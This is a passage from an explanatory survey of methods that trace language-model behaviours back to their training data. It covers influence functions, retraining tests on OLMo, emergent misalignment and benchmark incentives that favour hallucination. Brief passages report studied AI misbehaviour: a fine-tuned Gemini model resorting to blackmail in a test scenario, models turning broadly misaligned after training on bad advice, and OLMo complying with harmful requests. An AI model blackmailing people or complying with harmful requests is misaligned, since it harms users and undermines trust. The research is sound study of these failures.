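Most of the bias came from outside the 1,000 articles, which were 0.07% of the newspaper, although removing them was an easy way to change this particular measurement. Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the top articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and that a few documents can move the vector of a rare word a long way. The test averages over so few words that moving one or two of them changes the result. The obituaries were also presumably accurate, so deleting them compensates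 for the shortage of women in the profession and in the newspaper's coverage of it, but doesn't correct an error in the archive.

### Approximations for language models

Language models do not divide into separate parts as neatly as GloVe does. Even a model with 100 million weights, small by today's standards, would have a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) nevertheless applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

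EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and a full table of their curvature would have a trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the input that the weight multiplies times an error signal that training passes back from the output. EK-FAC treats inputs and error signals as statistically independent, which lets it approximate the large table with two small ones, each 1,000 by 1,000, and store two million entries instead of a trillion. Because they are not really independent, EK-FAC then measures the curvature along the main directions again to remove part of the resulting error.

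Grosse and colleagues found that the influence of training examples was more abstract in larger models and depended less on shared wording. They also found that influence fell to almost nothing when key phrases appeared in reverse order, so a training sentence that names a company and then its founder would contribute little when the model completes a sentence that names the founder first.

Even with EK-FAC, the method takes a lot of computation. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for one prompt to a model with about a billion weights.

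A cheaper approach does without the Hessian. TracIn, by Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training process itself. When training takes a step on example z with learning rate η, it changes the weights by −η∇L(z). The loss on a test example z′ therefore changes by about

−η ∇L(z′)ᵀ ∇L(z).

If the two gradients are (1, 1) and (2, −1), their dot product is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the step lowers the test loss by roughly 0.1. The total contribution of z is the sum of these amounts over every step that used it. In practice, TracIn sums over only a few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this may make the estimate less accurate.

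*LESS* (2024) adapts the idea to fine-tuning language models. It chooses training data for a particular task by comparing the directions of the gradients and ignoring their lengths. Training on the selected 5% of examples often gave better results than training on all of them, and beat training on a random 5% by two to five points. This is good evidence that similar gradients identify useful examples, though a method can choose useful data without finding what caused a given behavior.

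### Attributing a concept instead of an output

Researchers who apply influence functions to language models usually let φ be the loss on one output. That is a poor choice for broad behaviors such as flattery. A flattering answer to a tax question also contains many words about tax, so the highest scores may go to documents on tax law.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output with a direction inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a direction v in which the activations differ between, for example, flattering and candid answers. Concept Influence sets φ to v · a(x), which measures how far the activations a for a prompt x point in that direction, and keeps the rest of the formula unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary influence functions traced a model's response about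 violent revenge to groups of documents on legal and tax matters, whereas the new version traced it to groups on historical oppression and criminality.

Kowal and colleagues also show how their formula relates to much simpler methods. If we ignore the Hessian and assume that a change in the weights affects the activations for all inputs alike, the formula simplifies to v · ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activations. Up to sign, this measures how strongly training on z pushes the activations along v. One can estimate this push by comparing the activations for the answer in the training data with those for the model's own answer. Leaving out the model's own answer gives v · a(z), which measures only how much the example resembles the concept. On 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, comparing the two answers took 142 seconds, and computing v · a(z) took 57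 seconds.

The methods were tested on datasets that cause emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest and then retraining reduced the harmful trait more than doing the same with ordinary influence functions. Simple resemblance sometimes failed completely on wrong solutions to school math problems. This is not surprising, since a wrong solution doesn't look malicious even if training on it makes the model more malicious. The approach also requires someone to name the concept beforehand and find a direction that represents it, so it helps little with patterns nobody has noticed yet.

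### Do the top-ranked examples contain the pattern?

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum and that the Hessian had an inverse. Neither is usually true of neural networks. Developers stop training early, and the loss is flat in many directions, where dividing by the curvature would give enormous or meaningless numbers. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature. In a direction with curvature 0.01, adding 0.1 reduces the predicted movement for a push of 1 from 100 to about 9, so the score no longer estimates quite the same thing.

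In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights need not bring a corresponding change in its behavior.

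In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result from a better-controlled test. They used small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To establish which sentences had taught a model a rule of grammar, such as the one that allows "the boy hurt himself" but not "the boy hurt herself", they trained one model with all the sentences they could find that used the construction and another without them. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then scored each training sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version of an item than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those withheld from the second model.

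The proportion was as high as 86% for sentences of the type "there are few cars", at most 51% for the order of words in questions and for words like "anymore", and 30% for "himself" and "herself". For facts such as the capital of France, it was at most 35%. K-FAC, a slightly simpler method related to EK-FAC, worked best on grammar, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the worst of the three methods compared.

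Some of the apparent misses may be real causes. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. This explanation is less convincing for facts. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, giving a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

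A model's knowledge of many facts may not depend on any small set of training sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that connected the two halves of each fact, one model's accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Social stereotypes are probably spread at least as widely across the training data.

The test also used a correct and an incorrect version of each sentence, and such pairs are often unavailable. For "himself" and words like "anymore", scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough. A developer investigating a hiring model could construct suitable pairs, such as two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name.

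### Influence and plain text similarity

A keyword search takes very little compute compared with influence scores, so the scores need to improve on its results. Sindlinger and colleagues compared them with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found the "himself" sentences perfectly, an easy task because they all contain the word. It did about as well as the best influence method on questions, and worse on everything else.

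Anders and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of ranking agree. They had six language models complete 100 prompts and ranked 100,000 documents for each response, once by word overlap with BM25 and once by influence with EK-FAC. For OLMo2-1B, the two lists of the top 100 documents had 11% in common, compared with 0.1% expected for unrelated rankings. With plain gradients in place of EK-FAC, the overlap was 1%. Of BM25's top 100, 34% were among the top 1,000 by influence, while 28% of the top 100 by influence were among BM25's top 1,000.

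They suggest searching by keyword first and refining the result with influence scores. That would save a lot of computing but discard many documents that rank high by influence and share few words with the response. They also did not remove any documents and retrain, so agreement between the two rankings doesn't show that either is right.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five kinds of fine-tuning data. They measured how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients. It never exceeded 65% when one method used gradients and the other used keywords or the model's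 internal activations. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. This is a good reason not to blame a document's author or supplier based on one method's score.

### Chance and timing

Training a model twice on the same data gives different results, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice and changed only the order of two images of the same class. One image had a high influence when it came early and a much lower influence when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and a third method gave inconsistent rankings when the data were shuffled.

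Averaging over many trainings does not entirely solve the problem. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point but only one time in ten. The averages are equal, but a developer who retrains once should remove the first example, while one who retrains many times and keeps the best model should remove the second.

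f-INE scores a training example by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether it had been included. It estimates this in a single run by comparing gradient similarities for batches of data with and without the example. To test their method, the researchers added 50 instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset for Llama-3.1-8B. f-INE ranked more than 60% of these in the top fifth of the dataset, compared with 44% for LESS and the 20% expected by chance. Across three runs, its scores also varied 64% less than those of LESS, relative to their size. However, more than a third of the planted examples may have fallen outside the top fifth, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

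A training example can help a model at one point in training and hurt it later. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. The example "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" in the first stage, when it only mattered that both are animals, but hurt it in the second. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the reversal. Leaving an example out for only a short period had the largest effect when that period coincided with the predicted peak of the example's influence.

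Similar reversals appeared in Pythia, a family of language models, under a version of influence that doesn't need the Hessian. Very early in training, opening brackets helped the models learn about closing brackets and vice versa, but soon afterwards each began to interfere with learning the other.

This makes it harder to interpret the results of methods like TracIn that add up an example's contributions over time. If an example lowers the loss on some output by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later, its total is zero. That may be the right answer for a developer who wants to know whether deleting the example would change the finished model, but it would mislead one who wants to know how the model learned the pattern, since the example could have been essential when the pattern first appeared.

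## Does changing the traced examples remove the pattern?

In a retraining test, researchers remove or alter the examples with the highest attribution scores, train again from the same starting point and measure how much of the pattern remains. The test comes close to the definition of an origin because it shows what would have happened if the suspected data had been different.

Removing data can weaken a pattern simply because a model that sees less data may learn less of everything. So researchers also retrain after removing the same number of random examples, and they attribute only the difference between the two results to the ranking. They check general ability too, because a model that can no longer answer questions properly will also give fewer unwanted answers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models for each dataset they tested,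 combining four random starting points with three orders of the examples, to allow for chance differences between runs.

### A success with preference pairs

The clearest success is in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, published by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. They compared the published versions of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after its training on 378,000 preference pairs. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request also set a 50-word limit, the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Harmful answers also rose sharply across 120 requests of this form from real conversations, and the effect was stronger in the larger OLMo 2 32B. Most tests of attribution use data that researchers have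 poisoned themselves, but nobody had planted this behavior.

To find the responsible pairs, the two researchers built a probe. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that the earlier version refused and the later version answered harmfully only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each of these, they subtracted the activations for the earlier version's refusal from those for the later version's answer, then averaged the differences into one direction. In every training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the accepted response's, and they ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched that direction. Adding the direction to the earlier version's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present, so the probe had picked up this behavior rather than harmfulness in general.

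In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected response refused. One accepted response was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The five lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite labels, and in one of them the accepted response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. So the dataset's labels were inconsistent about which requests should be refused.

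Xiao and Aranguri say that many of the top pairs appear mislabeled. GPT-4o graded responses from several language models against a rubric. The response with the highest grade was labeled accepted, and one chosen at random from the others was labeled rejected. The labels may therefore accurately reflect GPT-4o's grades, in which case the mistake was to use those grades as a proxy for which answer was better.

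Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same pairs cut them by 78%. The researchers also looked for source models whose accepted responses appeared unusually often among the top pairs. Dropping every pair with a response from the four worst of the 20 models cut harmful answers by 84%. This figure is not comparable with the 63%, because dropping four models would discard about 37% of all pairs if the 20 had contributed equally.

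Once built, the probe scored the whole dataset in about 12 hours on one H100 GPU, at a cost of $30. A version of the gradient method LESS, adapted to preference pairs, cost about $320. Having GPT-5-mini judge how much more toxic each accepted response was than the rejected one cost $500. When 30,000 pairs were removed, the probe gave the largest reduction, but the other two methods did better at the smallest number tested. Filtering had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

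The 63% reduction from filtering is better evidence about the behavior's origin than the 78% reduction from swapping labels, because filtering only removes examples. Swapping labels also adds up to 30,000 new examples of refusing, which would probably reduce harmful answers whatever had caused them. Filtering left more than a third of the behavior in place, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or the behavior had other causes.

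*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) later found the same kind of regression in Dolci, the preference dataset behind OLMo 3. The researchers predicted from the preference pairs alone which features of a model's responses would become more or less common. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes measured after training, or 58% when they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes OLMo, points out that this work required the individual pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes, which few developers publish.

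The repairs in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* were less complete than its predictions. They restored the lost refusals but only partly reduced the model's habits of inventing web links on sensitive topics and praising nonsensical theories of physics. Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in 5% of the prompts and tried to remove them by filtering out the relevant words. Filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence than for a habit of mentioning goblins, which depends on specific words.

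### Seven behaviors that mostly survived filtering

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected filtering to work on the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 7B. They chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
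- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored 25,000 training examples for each behavior with an LLM judge, a probe, a method based on changes in activations, and the influence-function approximation EK-FAC. They then removed the highest-scoring 10%, and later 25%, and retrained. Except for refusal, this was generally no better than removing random examples. Filtering with a probe did seem to remove the references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed. On all the other behaviors, too, the resulting model resembled the model before fine-tuning, so it had hardly learned to be an assistant.

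Removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, which is especially odd because only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern". But the LLM judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, so it may not have removed every example with the phrase.

Rosser and Lee didn't need a ranking to find bold text. They stripped the double asterisks that mark it from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. They also trained the model on coding problems alone. It still leaned liberal and presented both sides, and it still used bold text and validated feelings, though to a lesser degree. Refusals did not increase. When they added the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data, the refusals came back, which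 is good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse.

The methods could find bad data. As a positive control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Bad advice among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
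|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

The control does not cover every reason the main experiment might have failed. The fine-tuning used only 1% of the data from the real run and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the full model. The resulting model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5% for the model before fine-tuning. Much of what looked like a change in the model's opinions or manners may therefore have been a change in how often it answered at all. Each behavior also had only 100 test questions. If half the answers show a behavior, the standard error is five percentage points, so the test could easily miss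 a modest effect.

### When the data are the cause but removal fails

In the positive control, removing a random half of the bad advice lowered misalignment by only about a quarter. Paulo and colleagues found even more redundancy in a set of 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After OLMo 3 7B was trained on the full set, 45% of its answers were misaligned, and removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

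The bad advice clearly caused the misaligned answers, since the model almost never gave them before it was trained on that advice. But a developer who removed the worst fifth and retrained would have seen misaligned answers drop by only five points, and might have concluded that most of the data weren't responsible. When many small subsets can each produce a behavior, removing one leaves plenty of others. A failed removal therefore doesn't rule out the data as the cause, although a successful one, with its controls, is good evidence that the removed examples contributed to the behavior.

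Such redundancy explains less of what happened with OLMo 3. Coding problems presumably contain few political opinions, so the code-only model did not have hundreds of spare examples of liberal answers to learn from. The model's behavior must have come from something subtler in the coding data or from an earlier stage of training.

### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee favor the second explanation, that fine-tuning elicits the behavior rather than teaching it, meaning that it brings out something earlier training had created. They think OLMo 3 had already learned characters who behave like typical chatbots, including their formatting, balanced answers and mild politics. If so, any fine-tuning that made the model act as an assistant would bring out the whole character, even if the examples were all about code.

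Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a way to make the distinction precise. Language models give almost every possible text some probability, so it is not enough to ask whether the earlier model could have produced a behavior. They ask whether it could do so in practice, within a limited number of attempts. For training on rewards with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, the best new probability of a response y to a prompt x is

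q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β),

where p₀ is the earlier model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model shows a behavior in one answer out of 1,000, and answers with the behavior earn a reward 7β higher than answers without it. The odds of the behavior rise by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, and it now appears in roughly half of all answers. A user would think the model had learned something new, but anybody who had sampled the earlier model a few thousand times would have seen it already.

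Rosser and Lee ran a similar test. They took answers in which the published OLMo 3 showed a behavior, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. For most behaviors, it continued much as the finished model did. The exceptions were refusal and the validation of feelings, which they conclude were taught by fine-tuning rather than elicited. Elicitation is also plausible because, before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through a "mid-training" stage of 100 billion tokens that includes instructions and worked reasoning, some of it from a collection that the fine-tuning data also draw on.

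They then repeated parts of the experiment on a version of the model from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings, and the code-only model differed more from the fully fine-tuned one. We would expect both changes if mid-training had created much of the assistant character. But the fine-tuned model still showed mostly the same behaviors, so mid-training cannot be their only source.

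The rival explanation is that fine-tuning did teach the behaviors, through slight traces in many examples. A coding answer might be a little more deferential or neatly laid out than necessary, and the effects of thousands of such answers could add up. This explanation fits the validation of feelings better than the other one does, because fine-tuning seems to have taught that behavior but filtering did not remove it. Rosser and Lee say that more work would be needed to confirm their own explanation.

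If they are right, most of these behaviors do not come from the fine-tuning data but may still come from text the model saw before fine-tuning.

### Looking for the source in web text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, to find features that the fine-tuning had strengthened. Some represented sarcasm, manipulation or requests for an "evil" assistant. When they strengthened one such feature in Gemma 3 27B without any harmful fine-tuning, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The model therefore already had features that could produce the harmful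 character before it was trained on the bad advice.

The researchers next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. Stories and fan pages about villains ranked high, as did accounts of domination and coercive control. The sarcasm features responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject, often in blogs and opinion pieces.

Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents to inspire new prompts and responses, the rate reached 10.4% with far less incoherence, while new pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0% in the same model. Both the content and its form therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role, which a story about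 a villain would not do by itself.

This fits the elicitation reading, but the team did not test the pattern's origin by retraining a model. The million documents came from an open collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data, and a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Settling the question would require pretraining one model with such documents and another without them, which was beyond the team's budget.

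### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

An experiment requiring fewer resources could test whether fine-tuning elicits a behavior the model could already produce or teaches it through slight traces spread across many answers. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same coding problems, one with answers from a model that has the behavior and the other with answers from an equally capable assistant that lacks it. If fine-tuning merely elicits the behavior, both copies should show it, but if the traces teach it, only the first should.

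Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2026) ran a similar experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, though with other behaviors and with prompts of all kinds. They fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied which model had written the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared with OLMo's original responses or with new ones from two other companies' models. The responses must have transmitted these traits, since the base model and the prompts stayed the same. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, depended little on which model wrote the responses.

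The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about the year, even though Gemini had written all the other responses. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Replacement and deletion had the same effects on blackmail when applied to 540 prompts that involved role-play. The team suspects that when the clearest examples are deleted, the model still learns the pattern from related behavior in the remaining ones. Replacement works better because the new responses show the model what to do instead.

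The bold-text experiment is more informative than the other failures in OLMo 3 because it replaced the examples instead of deleting them. The model saw the same answers in plain text, with the asterisks stripped out. It still produced bold text, which suggests that it had learned the pattern earlier, although headings and lists in the answers could have maintained the association with bold text. The result is surprising enough to need replication.

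Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared reweighting the traced examples with rewriting them. They used EK-FAC influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models, they took the most influential 2.5% of the data and deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Influence functions predict the effects of deletion and doubling, but the measured effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses so that they declined to answer made the models decline more often, and rewriting them so that they gave an answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

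The results were similar when OLMo 2 7B was tested on harmful requests. Its safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, was 0.84. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal most left the score at 0.83, but rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting them to refuse raised it only to 0.86, and the model's score on a test of answering harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

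Influence scores can therefore help choose where to make a repair even when they fail to predict the effect of deletion. They are weaker evidence of the pattern's origin, because rewriting an example adds a new cause as well as removing an old one. When Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples so that they complied, the HarmBench score also fell, to 0.63, although deleting random examples had lowered it only to 0.81.

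## Is the fault in what the model was trained to optimize?

Removing or rewriting training examples helps when some of them are bad. But a model can fit an error-free training file well and still produce an unwanted pattern if the developer trained it to predict the wrong thing.

### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex health problems extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients who need it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and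 the label its developers had chosen. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

The label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The algorithm predicted them from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Its predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients, so someone who checked only the costs would have found little sign of bias. At the median score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

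At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The scores didn't reflect this difference because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by physicians.

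Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and a hospital admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $8,000. A White patient then needs four conditions to be admitted, and a Black patient needs five. More records or better cost predictions would not change that.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label could not be expected to raise it that far, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can predict perfectly.

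Obermeyer and colleagues also tested the objective by training three models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
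| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients but made the predictions of costs less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

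The new labels may not remove the problem entirely. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and patients who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed conditions. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the one the researchers measured.

There were reasons to choose cost as the label. The programs exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The pattern also had a source outside the algorithm, in the unequal care that Black patients received. But no developer can repair that, while the manufacturer could change the label and keep the rest of its system.

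### Imitating what people write

Pretraining also uses a proxy label, because developers want a language model to give true answers but train it to predict what people write, and people write many false things. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. When GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643), it had not learned multiplication well enough from its examples, and fitting the data better would have helped. But when it answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a better fit would only have made that answer more likely. Lin and colleagues see the same problem in models that write buggy code after training on public code.

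The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly. A human participant with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time. The best model, the largest GPT-3, scored 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and only 20% with the standard prompt. Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest was 17 percentage points less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size.

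The questions do not seem to have been merely tricky for large models, even though Lin and colleagues had discarded many that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although nobody had selected the questions against it. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference.

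Part of the decline came from the scoring, which counted "I have no comment" as a true answer. The smallest GPT-3 gave informative answers 73% of the time and the largest 98%, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14% to 18%. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question.

The models also had to give the likeliest answer every time. As with PULSE's faces, this amplifies whatever is most common, so a model could repeat a superstition in every answer even if only a small majority of texts did.

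Larger models no longer tend to score lower on TruthfulQA. Models that developers had fine-tuned on human preferences, or given a web browser, soon did better, and Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now tend to score highest. On a new version with one true and one false answer to each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Even base models now seem to improve with size, which suggests that a better predictor of text doesn't necessarily repeat more myths. But they still score well below chat models of similar general ability. This is good evidence that imitation was a large part of the problem, since a chat model differs from its base model mainly in the training it receives after learning to imitate web text.

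More recent scores are hard to interpret. LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA Leaderboard* has a top score of only 77.5%, from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and the next two models are also fairly small. *Judging by the cover* (September 2026) found that a simple classifier could pick the true answer 68.9% of the time on the two-answer version without seeing the question, using six features of style, such as whether an answer begins with "No". That was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models then on the leaderboard. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), a decision tree reached 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version with the question hidden. A model that scores in this range may have learned to avoid common misconceptions, or it may have learned only what true answers in this test tend to look like.

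### Why a model guesses when it does not know

Unlike imitative falsehoods, an invented birthday usually doesn't occur in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theory of hallucination, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. By that definition, a model makes an error when it invents a birthday but not when it repeats a popular myth.

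Training with log loss favors guessing a date over answering "I don't know", even when every date in the training text is correct. Suppose that in this text a date always follows the words "was born on", and the model cannot predict which one. If it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, its loss is ln 365, or 5.9. If it puts 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss is ln 3,650, or 8.2.

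Kalai and colleagues make the argument general by turning a language model into a classifier. They take a mixture of half true and half false statements, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's own rate of false statements is at least

2m − V/E − δ,

where m is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong, V and E are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, m is close to one half, so almost everything it says about them must be false unless δ is large. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, and pretraining pushes δ down.

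Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers usually judge it with tests that mark each answer right or wrong. If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

One proposal is to tell the model that a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing.

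Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried such scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each question stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard scored higher than the plain model at every penalty. With penalties of three and nine points, all four plain models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

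This is convincing as an argument about incentives, but benchmarks are not training objectives. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not cause hallucinations directly. The effect depends on developers choosing models and training methods by their scores, or using the same right-or-wrong grades as rewards. The experiment with the four models did not retrain any of them, so we can't tell from it how many of their errors come from this kind of grading.

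### Where the goblins came from

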